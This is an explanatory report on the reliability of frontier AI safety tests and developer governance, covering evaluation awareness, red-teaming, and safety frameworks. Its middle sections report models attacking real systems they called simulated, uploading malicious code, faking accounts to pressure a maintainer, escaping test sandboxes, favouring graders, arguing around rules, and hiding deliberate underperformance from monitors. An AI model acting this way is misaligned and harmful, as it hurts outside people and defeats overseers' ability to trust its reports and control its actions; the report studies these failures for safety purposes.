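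Testers can make answers more consistent by lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. In *The Instability of Safety*, an average of 7.8% of prompts switched between refusal and compliance at the lowest temperature, compared with 19.4% at a temperature of 1. But Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour the tester is trying to measure. A pass at temperature zero doesn't show that the model is safe at the temperature its users get.

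### An attacker doesn't choose at random

All the limits so far apply to requests drawn at random. Suppose there are a million ways to word a dangerous request, and ten of them always get past the safeguards. The failure rate is 1 in 100,000, and a random sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including one of the ten. An attacker who finds one can use it every time and share it with others. The average failure rate is a reasonable guide to accidental harm from ordinary users, but a poor guide to harm from someone who is looking for the worst case.

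In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to estimate the worst case from a small test. For each prompt, they measure the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, even if it usually refuses. They then take the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend the trend to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to make predictions for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time.

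This forecast is much more informative than a count of failures, and a developer can use it to identify a risk before any test prompt has succeeded. However, it assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues modelled attackers who do not adapt to the model's answers. The trend does not cover a person who learns from each refusal or invents a new kind of attack.

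Testers can also search for the worst case by red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately attack the model. Kaur shows that how much evidence a failed attack provides depends on how well the method separates safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose a red team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts that draw no harmful response on a fixed benchmark used to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000. If the team breaks 90% of both kinds, its failure provides no evidence of which kind it attacked.

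These percentages are invented, and measuring real ones would require a set of models already known to be safe or unsafe, which probably doesn't exist for the most serious harms. A red team can instead report how skilled its members were and how long they tried, much as UK AISI reports the expert time needed to find a jailbreak.

### What a report should state

Readers can judge a pass only if the report gives them enough information to apply the decision rule themselves. Miller recommends publishing the standard error, the number of questions and the number of groups they fall into. Researchers at Princeton University would add the variation between runs of each task and the worst outcomes. Vaccaro and colleagues want developers to register their plans before the study and publish results with and without corrections for multiple comparisons. The table applies these and the earlier points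 to the invented uplift study.

| What to state | Entry for the study with 60 people per group |
|---|---|
| Threshold and margin, and when the tester set them | 10 percentage points, no margin, set before recruitment |
| Estimate, interval and confidence level | +2 points; 95% interval from −11 to +15 |
| Number of independent units | 120 people, with one main outcome each |
| What the result is meant to cover | Novices like the participants, using this version of the model |
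| Repeated runs or attempts | How often each person tried, and how much the results varied |
| Other tests and analyses | Every one carried out, including any the developer abandoned |
| Search for the worst case | None; participants did not try to defeat safeguards |
| Verdict | Inconclusive |

The verdict needs its own entry because a developer could truthfully say that this study found no significant uplift, and many readers would take that as a pass.

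## Do models behave under test as they do in use?

A statistically solid test result can still lack external validity, meaning that it doesn't hold in real use. The test setting may differ from real use, the model may change or gain tools after the test, or the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

Differences between tests and real use can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is in use. Testers often switch off the safeguards for a hacking test, which makes the model more dangerous than the version the public gets. But test tasks usually have a solution, while people often give models impossible tasks. In its September 2026 review of its own testing incidents, Anthropic wrote that it had never tried a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted systems.

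The second gap appears whenever a developer changes a model. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models. Only the first was trained on a few tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. Employees found the second version much more usable. It scored slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends, but the difference was within the variation seen between earlier training runs. Anthropic chose the second version, and now says that dropping the tasks was a mistake that probably made the model behave worse. Even retesting the changed model gave little warning in this case. Customers widen the gap further when they connect a model to their own servers or accounts.

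### How often do models recognise a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) by asking models to tell records of tests from records of real use. They used 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one random test record and one random real one, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test record as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline and 50% for guessing. Models can often spot a test when asked to, but they may not raise the question unprompted or act on the answer.

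Agents can also investigate their surroundings. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an agent that the institute ran in a sandbox in early 2026, with countermeasures meant to hide who was running it. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

The most detailed recent measurements come from Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The researchers, from UK AISI, gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a stated target. Another model simulated the environment and made up the result of every action. The researchers counted how often each model targeted people or projects outside the exercise, and searched its written reasoning for signs of suspicion.

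The researchers distinguished two kinds of suspicion. A model may suspect that its surroundings are simulated, which is unremarkable in a hacking exercise, or that someone is testing its alignment. Mythos 5 mentioned the second possibility in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers included a test of alignment. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but a search of the reasoning alone would probably have underestimated what the model could work out. As for the first kind, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other six models.

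Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rate was 8% for Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. Anthropic's newer models look much safer than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that they were in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the drop to better alignment.

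Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 90% of runs, the tester will see misbehaviour in only 1% of all runs. The tester could discard the runs in which the model suspects a test, but the remaining runs give an accurate rate only if suspicion arises at random. A model is probably most suspicious in the scenarios that offer the most obvious temptation to misbehave.

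### Real systems that models treated as simulated

Models can also make the opposite mistake. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models under test had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The company disclosed a fourth incident in September. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside company. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and none of the prompts listed the systems in scope. The table summarises Anthropic's findings.

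| Model | What it took its setting to be | What replays found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulation, despite strong evidence that it was real | More signs of reality changed what the model said but not what it did |
| An internal research model | A replica of the whole internet, until it realised its mistake and stopped | It usually carried on from the point where it had originally stopped |
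| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | It attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised this |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines that belonged to the exercise | None yet; Anthropic found this case last |

Anthropic first concluded that these were closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. In September it withdrew that conclusion, saying it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now blames two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done.

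Mythos 5's case was the most serious. It uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic later showed each output from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence at about 1% of its actions, and at 72% it had described what it saw as a simulation. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Anthropic asked the copies directly while the original was working on a task. But that can't explain why the original so often volunteered the wrong answer.

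In a replay, researchers restart a model from some point in the record, usually after editing what it has seen. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, it wrote that the target might be real about 11% of the time, and 88% of the time when signs of a real system were added. It went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

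UK AISI had deliberately given its models open internet access. Its *Incident Report* says it tests models under such permissive conditions, with some safety filters also off, to see what they could do if someone misused them. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst of these, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it, while its reasoning referred to the people involved as "personas". Cyber Daily reports that the institute had misconfigured the tasks so that they had no apparent solution, and had not thought that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions to avoid this kind of deception.

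Järviniemi and colleagues replayed this incident with simulated tools. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, inserting up to 16 statements that gave evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 replays. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person. A section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the number to three in 25. The researchers conclude that Mythos 5 probably engages in motivated reasoning. They suspect that its training favoured finishing tasks, but did not have the information about its training needed to check this.

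OpenAI's case was different because its models had to break out of their test environment before they could reach anyone. They then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI (2026) said that no model it was about to release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face, and that it had deactivated the research prototype involved.

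Anthropic built a simplified simulation of this attack and told its models that they were in a hacking test. None of its eight released models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in scoring attacked it in 38% of runs. This suggests that rewarding a model for cheating can lead to worse behaviour, but it can't establish why OpenAI's models acted as they did.

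Two more developers reported incidents that summer. According to Axios, Meta said one of its models had hacked real systems during testing before release. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Google's statement that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems.

### Too bad or too good?

A model may act worse under test than in use if it treats its surroundings as simulated, and better if it suspects that its alignment is being tested. Both kinds of suspicion can occur in the same run, so a tester cannot assume that the errors will cancel out or tell which is larger.

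The rates of harmful behaviour in Anthropic's own simulated hacking exercise are hard to interpret. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In all of those runs, the model had correctly described the environment, or the people in it, as fake. The model playing the environment was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic does not know how often real users create such conditions. It therefore advises caution about the absolute rates.

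UK AISI's figures were 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. These differ from Anthropic's partly because Anthropic counted actions such as faking an identity, while UK AISI counted only attempts to deliver malicious code. Both teams found Mythos 5 the worst of the models they tested. But a developer with a limit of 5% would pass Mythos 5.1 on one test and fail it on the other, so results like these are much better for comparing models than for deciding whether a model meets a threshold.

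The incidents are a strong argument against ignoring harmful actions whenever the model said it was in a simulation, because the models said the same thing when they were attacking real systems. Models also say this outside tests. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI reported that models raised the idea of being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment even if the model has noticed that it is in one.

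### Training that favours the grader

A model might behave well under test because training taught it to please whoever is grading it. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for this tendency in OpenAI's o3. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research, used versions of the model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed whose wishes it followed. Later versions sided with the grader more often.

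If a model acts on its beliefs about what a grader will reward, a good score predicts good behaviour only when the model expects to be graded or when the grader rewards what the user wants. The experiment covers one training run, and the researchers implanted the conflicting beliefs in the model, so the result is evidence of the direction in which this kind of training shifts behaviour but does not measure how released models behave.

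Traces of the same habit appear in ordinary training. Anthropic used a classifier to find episodes in which Mythos 5 argued its way around a rule it had recognised. The classifier flagged only about 2% to 3% of all episodes, and the share did not rise during training. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model reasoned that the tests would not check for the violation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for one visible form of the problem, in which a model's written reasoning turns to how it will be graded or rewarded. This measure does not capture such thoughts if the model doesn't write them down.

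### Remedies and their limits

More realistic tests would reduce both kinds of suspicion. Anthropic is adding impossible tasks, runs of thousands of steps and scenarios with several agents. Such tests are hard to make convincing, because a language model usually writes the messages from the supposed humans, and these can sound machine-written. UK AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the replays because the model suspected a simulation too often for the results to be reliable. The surest way to make internet access in a test look real is to provide real access, as UK AISI did in July. It has since stopped giving models internet access by default in its hacking tests, which makes the tests safer but gives models one more clue that they are being tested.

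Testers can also examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it says. Anthropic used one tool that turns this activity into a paragraph of text and another that measures how closely it matches particular words. The results weakly suggested that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. But the first tool's text can include invented details, and the second gives only scores for single words. Anthropic still trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to questions more, even though its own investigation showed how misleading those can be. For now, internal evidence can give testers reason to doubt a model's account of itself, but it is too uncertain to decide whether the model passes a safety test.

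When testers replay real tasks, they don't have to invent a believable scenario. Replays can also show how much of an outcome was luck. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack when it identified the target as a real company, but when Anthropic restarted it from that point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time. Mythos 5.1 stopped about 14% of the time, and most of the other models never did.

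However, a replay starts a model partway through a task, with a history it may not have produced itself. In replays from the decisive point in the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 declined to take the next step every time, while Mythos 5 itself declined about 23% of the time. At a similar point in the research model's record, Opus 5 almost never declined. If Opus 5 had started either task from the beginning, it might never have reached these points, or might have reached them differently. Most of these replays also lasted only one step. Replays are useful for finding out what changes a model's behaviour, but they give a poor estimate of how often it will misbehave.

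Monitoring after release is the only remedy based on actual use, and it can cover all three gaps. A separate NIST document, AI 800-4, covers the challenges of monitoring AI systems in use. Anthropic ran into some of these challenges when it tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. One monitor, which reviews records after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as unreal. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the prompts, actions and results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

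Hiding the reasoning would not have worked everywhere. The same monitor caught the internal research model's attack only because the model wrote about the harm it had done. Another monitor, which blocks dangerous actions before they happen, would have stopped 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. A developer would probably have to run several monitors that each see different information, and test them against models that argue their way past a rule. None of this helps with a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't see what people do with it.

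### When the test itself causes harm

Testers also have to prepare in case a test hurts someone. NIST has practices for incident readiness during testing, and the cases of 2026 show why testers need them. UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July, contained the incident within about an hour, and published a report a week later. Whether a tester must report an incident is a question for accountability frameworks.

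Anthropic took much longer to find some of its incidents. Its first search covered about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, but missed other tests that also had access. Anthropic therefore found an incident from January only in August, while collecting records for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Searching would be far easier for a tester that logs which runs can reach outside systems.

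In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic set out changes including monitors that halt a run when a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Anthropic also set requirements that outside testers must meet before running unreleased models without safeguards against hacking.

Testers should also tell the model which systems it may access, but they can't rely on this to contain it. In replays of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. The real runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

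## What do developers do in testing their own models, and how well?

Anthropic could search 481 million records for incidents because it had stored them. Developers hold most of the evidence about their models and carry out most of the steps between a safety requirement and its consequences.

| What the developer does | Why others can't easily do it | How self-interest can affect it |
|---|---|---|
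| Writes the thresholds | It learns first what a new model might be able to do | A vague or high threshold is easier to stay under |
| Builds and runs the tests | It has the model, the training data and the computing power | It may stop trying to raise a low score on a dangerous task |
| Supplies versions without safeguards | Only someone with the weights can make them | It can limit what outside testers see, and for how long |
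| Judges the results | It knows how it trained the model | It can read an unclear result as a pass |
| Decides on release | It owns the model | A delay costs sales and helps rivals |
| Publishes a system card or risk report | It has the unpublished results | It can leave out a bad one |
| Keeps the records | The logs are on its computers | Nobody can hold missing records against it |

A system card describes a new model's tests and safeguards, while a risk report argues more directly about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

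Outsiders can question a model through its public interface, but safety testing often requires more access. Testers need the weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, to make a version that doesn't refuse requests. They need the training data to check whether test questions leaked into it. To find a danger early enough to change the training, they need unfinished versions that exist only inside the company. Testing can also take a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for ways round GPT-6 Astra's safeguards used the equivalent of 200,000 hours, or almost 23 years, on a single A100, an older AI chip.

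A developer that loses money when its model fails a safety test has a conflict of interest in running that test, though this need not lead to fraud. Suppose a model scores 48% on a test where it must not exceed 50%. The developer could spend another week improving the prompts, which might raise the score, or it could treat the result as final. Both choices are defensible, but the extra week delays the launch. If the developer repeatedly chooses to stop early, the model can look safer than it is without anyone making a false statement. Developers also have reasons to test honestly, since a dangerous model can hurt their customers and their reputation. Those reasons are weakest when the harm would fall on people who aren't their customers and nobody could trace it to the model.

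### One model from threshold to release

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is unusually well documented. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had "Critical" hacking ability, the top level in its framework (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level (*Path to Astra*, 2026), and it released the model two days later.

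A model is Critical if it can either find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used program for running JavaScript. OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data had included information about the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

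Staff then had Astra attack a real browser and a real operating system in a laboratory, supervising it without offering ideas. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but experts found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra broke into the official version after another 12 hours. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

Irregular, a security company that tested Astra separately, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and OpenAI could have cited that to argue that Astra fell short of the threshold. Instead, OpenAI chose the higher rating, which required stronger safeguards even for internal use, and delayed parts of the model's development and release. This is evidence that a developer will sometimes interpret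 an unclear result against its own interest. But OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face only weeks earlier, so a lower rating would have been hard to defend.

For biology, OpenAI used four tests of the practical knowledge that a novice would need. It set the threshold for three of them at about the score that beats 80% of experts, and for the fourth at the experts' consensus score. Because Astra often refused to answer, OpenAI also calculated an upper bound on its scores by counting every refusal as a success.

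| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded two of the thresholds on its unadjusted scores and three on its adjusted scores. OpenAI relied on the adjusted scores and treated the model as "High", one level below Critical. Testing a version trained not to refuse, as OpenAI did in its biology tests for the Critical level, would replace the assumption about refusals with a measurement.

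Astra stayed below the threshold on all four of those tests, which ask a model to predict the results of experiments on proteins and viruses. Three of the tests were new, and OpenAI admitted that their thresholds were difficult to set. It drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts to choose them. It also retired two older tests, one of them partly because early versions of the model had found a clue to the answers in the name of a computer setting. Changing tests and thresholds just before a release invites suspicion, but OpenAI also published Astra's results on the retired tests, which were below the old thresholds too, so the change did not decide the rating.

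Low scores are evidence of low ability only if the model was trying to do well. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment does not measure how often it would do this unprompted.

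OpenAI also had to judge whether the safeguards were strong enough for release. In a test of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside companies found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never attacked the decoy systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests. However, Astra tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in UK AISI's simulated runs, so the absence of attacks in one simulation is weak evidence about other settings. OpenAI added a similar warning to the system card six days after the release.

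Staff described the evidence on safeguards in an internal report. The company's Safety Advisory Group then made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided the safeguards were sufficient. The company published a summary that omits details attackers could use. "Sufficient" has no numerical definition, so outsiders can follow much more of the reasoning behind Astra's capability rating than behind its release.

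### Separating duties inside the company

A company can reduce its conflict of interest by making sure that the people who want to launch a model are not the ones who decide whether it passed. Measure 8.1 of the European Commission's code asks developers to divide responsibility for systemic risk into four parts:

- **Oversight** of the whole process, for example by a risk committee of the board.
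- **Ownership** of the risk, by executives whose work creates it, such as the head of research.
- **Support and monitoring**, by an executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance** that the process is adequate, by someone such as a head of internal audit, who reports to the board or another independent body.

Suppose the head of product wants to release a model whose virology score is close to the limit. The risk officer's staff assess the danger, the auditor checks that they followed the procedure, and the board committee can ask why the company thinks the risk is acceptable. A developer that adopts this arrangement, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have complied. Developers can also divide the duties differently, and smaller companies have simpler options.

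Few published frameworks described anything like this in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave nine of the twelve companies 10% or less for having a board risk committee, and seven of them 0% for internal audit. Only Anthropic scored above 25% for having an executive risk officer. OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, but its leadership can make decisions without the group. A board committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them.

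Even a perfect division of duties is limited, because everyone inside the company depends on its success. The code therefore also provides for outside assurance where appropriate, and it lists not retaliating against staff who report concerns to the authorities as one sign of a healthy risk culture.

Developers that sign the code give the AI Office a "Model Report" by the time they release a model, redacted only where national security laws require it. The office can therefore check claims that readers of a system card have to take on trust. Developers can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the office considers them to be acting in good faith and they hand over an interim version first. They update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. They must keep records of serious incidents for at least five years and technical documentation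 for at least ten years after release. They publish only a summary of the report, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

### Who tests the finished product?

A bank might connect Astra to its customers' accounts, or a laboratory might connect it to its equipment. OpenAI cannot test every combination, and the bank or laboratory cannot retrain the model. The code applies to models, not the systems other companies build from them, but under it developers should consider how others could foreseeably use a model. If new tools or changes in use undermine the original safety argument, the developer must update its Model Report. The developer must also tell companies that build on its model how to report serious incidents.

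The builder is better placed to test what the combined product can do. A bank, for instance, can use its own permissions and a copy of its systems to try to trick its assistant into making a payment.

Some safeguards work only if the companies building on a model choose to use them. OpenAI lets these companies attach a "safety identifier" to each request, so that it can act against one abusive user without cutting off a company's whole service. Large customers can also set up alerts for when a monitor suspects that Astra is acting outside its instructions. The monitoring itself depends on how the customer connects to the model. OpenAI does not run the monitor on one of its older interfaces, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. On another interface, it monitors some requests but can't link them together or pause the conversation automatically. Companies told that OpenAI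 monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour should therefore check whether this is true of their own connection.

### Grades for twelve frameworks

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, graded the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria. Many of the criteria came from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives overall scores from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A developer that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

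The marks for outside involvement in testing were among the lowest. No company scored above 25% for letting third parties vet or contribute to its evaluation protocols. Anthropic scored 50% and OpenAI 25% for letting outsiders repeat evaluations, though both allowed this only at their own discretion. All twelve companies scored 0% on committing to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

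The researchers intended a demanding standard, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company manages 18% of its risks. They graded only what companies promised to do, so a company with careful staff and a short policy could score lower than one that writes good policies and ignores them. They gave credit for having a threshold without judging whether it was low enough. Other graders rank the companies differently. Meta came slightly ahead of Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

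Several of the lowest scores are still hard to explain away, because they concern information that belongs in a public document. For example, a company that lets evaluators publish freely gains nothing by keeping that policy secret.

### What developers report about their tests

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the practices of eight developers with the European code, using indicators that cover models from 2025. It found elicitation methods to list for only three developers. Anthropic reported using flexible limits on computation, and versions of Claude that don't refuse. Google DeepMind reported giving its model 10 to 50 attempts at hacking tasks. OpenAI reported 12 attempts at some hacking tests, and scaffolding and further training "where relevant", but did not specify which tests used which technique. For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba,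 the entry is "Not Mentioned".

Five of the eight developers reported outside testing. The table gives the Future of Life Institute's findings for those five. The entry for the other three, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, is again "Not Mentioned".

| Developer | Testers it named | Longest continuous access before release | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | UK AISI and Apollo Research | No figure | Evaluators publish after company review |
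| OpenAI | Nine, including METR, UK AISI and the US testing centre | Two to three weeks | Company review for tests before release, none for tests of the released model |
| Google DeepMind | None | Three to five weeks | Its own experts rated the results and wrote the reports |
| xAI | None | More than five weeks | Evaluators publish after company review |
| Z.ai | A research academy under a Chinese ministry | No figure | Evaluators publish freely after release |

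A company marked "Not Mentioned" may still have done testing. The positive entries are also uncertain, since several come from the companies' own answers to a survey. xAI's access seems the most generous as described, but the company named no evaluators who could confirm the description. OpenAI's two to three weeks fall short of the 20 working days that the European code describes as appropriate for most evaluations. OpenAI's outside tests also finished only after staff across the company were already using the model, too late to prevent harm from internal use. Some of these practices have since changed, notably through the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in autumn 2026.

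### Have developers kept their promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on what they had publicly done to fulfil the commitments they made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The top six companies each scored at least 60%, and all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The study found that the commitments were often vaguely worded, and nobody had set up a way to monitor them. A low score may therefore mean that a company did little, that it did the work without disclosing it, or that it interpreted the commitments differently.

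The promise at Seoul to publish a safety framework is easier to check. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories had not published one, including all three Chinese companies. The other twelve had, which is still many more than before the summit.

A company may not follow the framework it publishes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, a short report on a model and its tests, although xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Grok 4 also exceeded the hacking thresholds in xAI's earlier draft framework, and the final version, published in August, no longer contained them. Outsiders cannot tell whether xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4.

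In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53, which obliges large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI broke the law by releasing models without these tiers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI published none for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

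OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the new document explained how its practices matched the rules. This partly answers the watchdog's allegation for hacking and biology, which the older framework covers, but it is a weaker answer for loss of control, which that framework does not rate. Astra's system card includes many tests of whether the model stays within its instructions, so OpenAI had measured behaviour relevant to loss of control, but it had not published the tier it promised. The allegation is not a legal finding.

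### Rewritten commitments

Developers can also change the commitments in their frameworks. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of the twelve frameworks that could still be found and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. For each change that mattered, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

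Eight of the revisions came with an account of what had changed, and those eight revisions contained 392 such changes. The accounts omitted 118 of them (30%). For another 134, they included only the general kind of commitment or left out how it had changed. In total, readers could not properly identify 64% of the changes. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

About three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, and the accounts were less likely to identify these changes than those that strengthened a commitment. For example, Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research once referred to accelerating progress from 2020–2024 rates, and gave doubling as an example. The new version referred only to "historical rates", but the announcement described the levels as "sharpened". OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable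 external research and government access", but its next version made outside evaluation discretionary, and the list of changes didn't mention this.

The three-quarters figure leaves out 173 new commitments. Counting them as changes lowers the share that weakened a commitment to just under half. A framework can therefore become longer and more detailed while its original promises get weaker. Zhu's coding is also open to question, because no other person checked it independently. The other coders were all versions of Claude, a language model made by one of the twelve companies. They agreed well on whether commitments had weakened, but less well on whether a change was properly announced in an account.

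The third version of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, removed its commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did. The company explained its reasons at length, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* treats this as an example of openness. But Zhu found that readers of the explanation could not properly identify 58 of the revision's 86 changes, so it was a poor substitute for a list of them. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction, which they could do with a marked-up copy of the text. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies for most revisions, but it didn't for this one.

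Developers have a reasonable argument for being able to revise their promises, because tests improve and early thresholds may turn out to measure the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum adds that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's frameworks have allowed for comparisons with competitors' risks. But if every company may relax its standards when another does, the least careful company can lower the standard for all of them.

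### Should safety claims be reproducible?

In May 2026, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues proposed that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, require reproducibility standards to address safety claims that nobody outside the company can check (*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*). They argue that in most of machine learning, researchers expect stronger evidence for more important claims, but that for the safety of leading models the reverse is often true. A developer may publish everything needed to repeat an ordinary benchmark but only a paragraph on whether its model helps with biological weapons.

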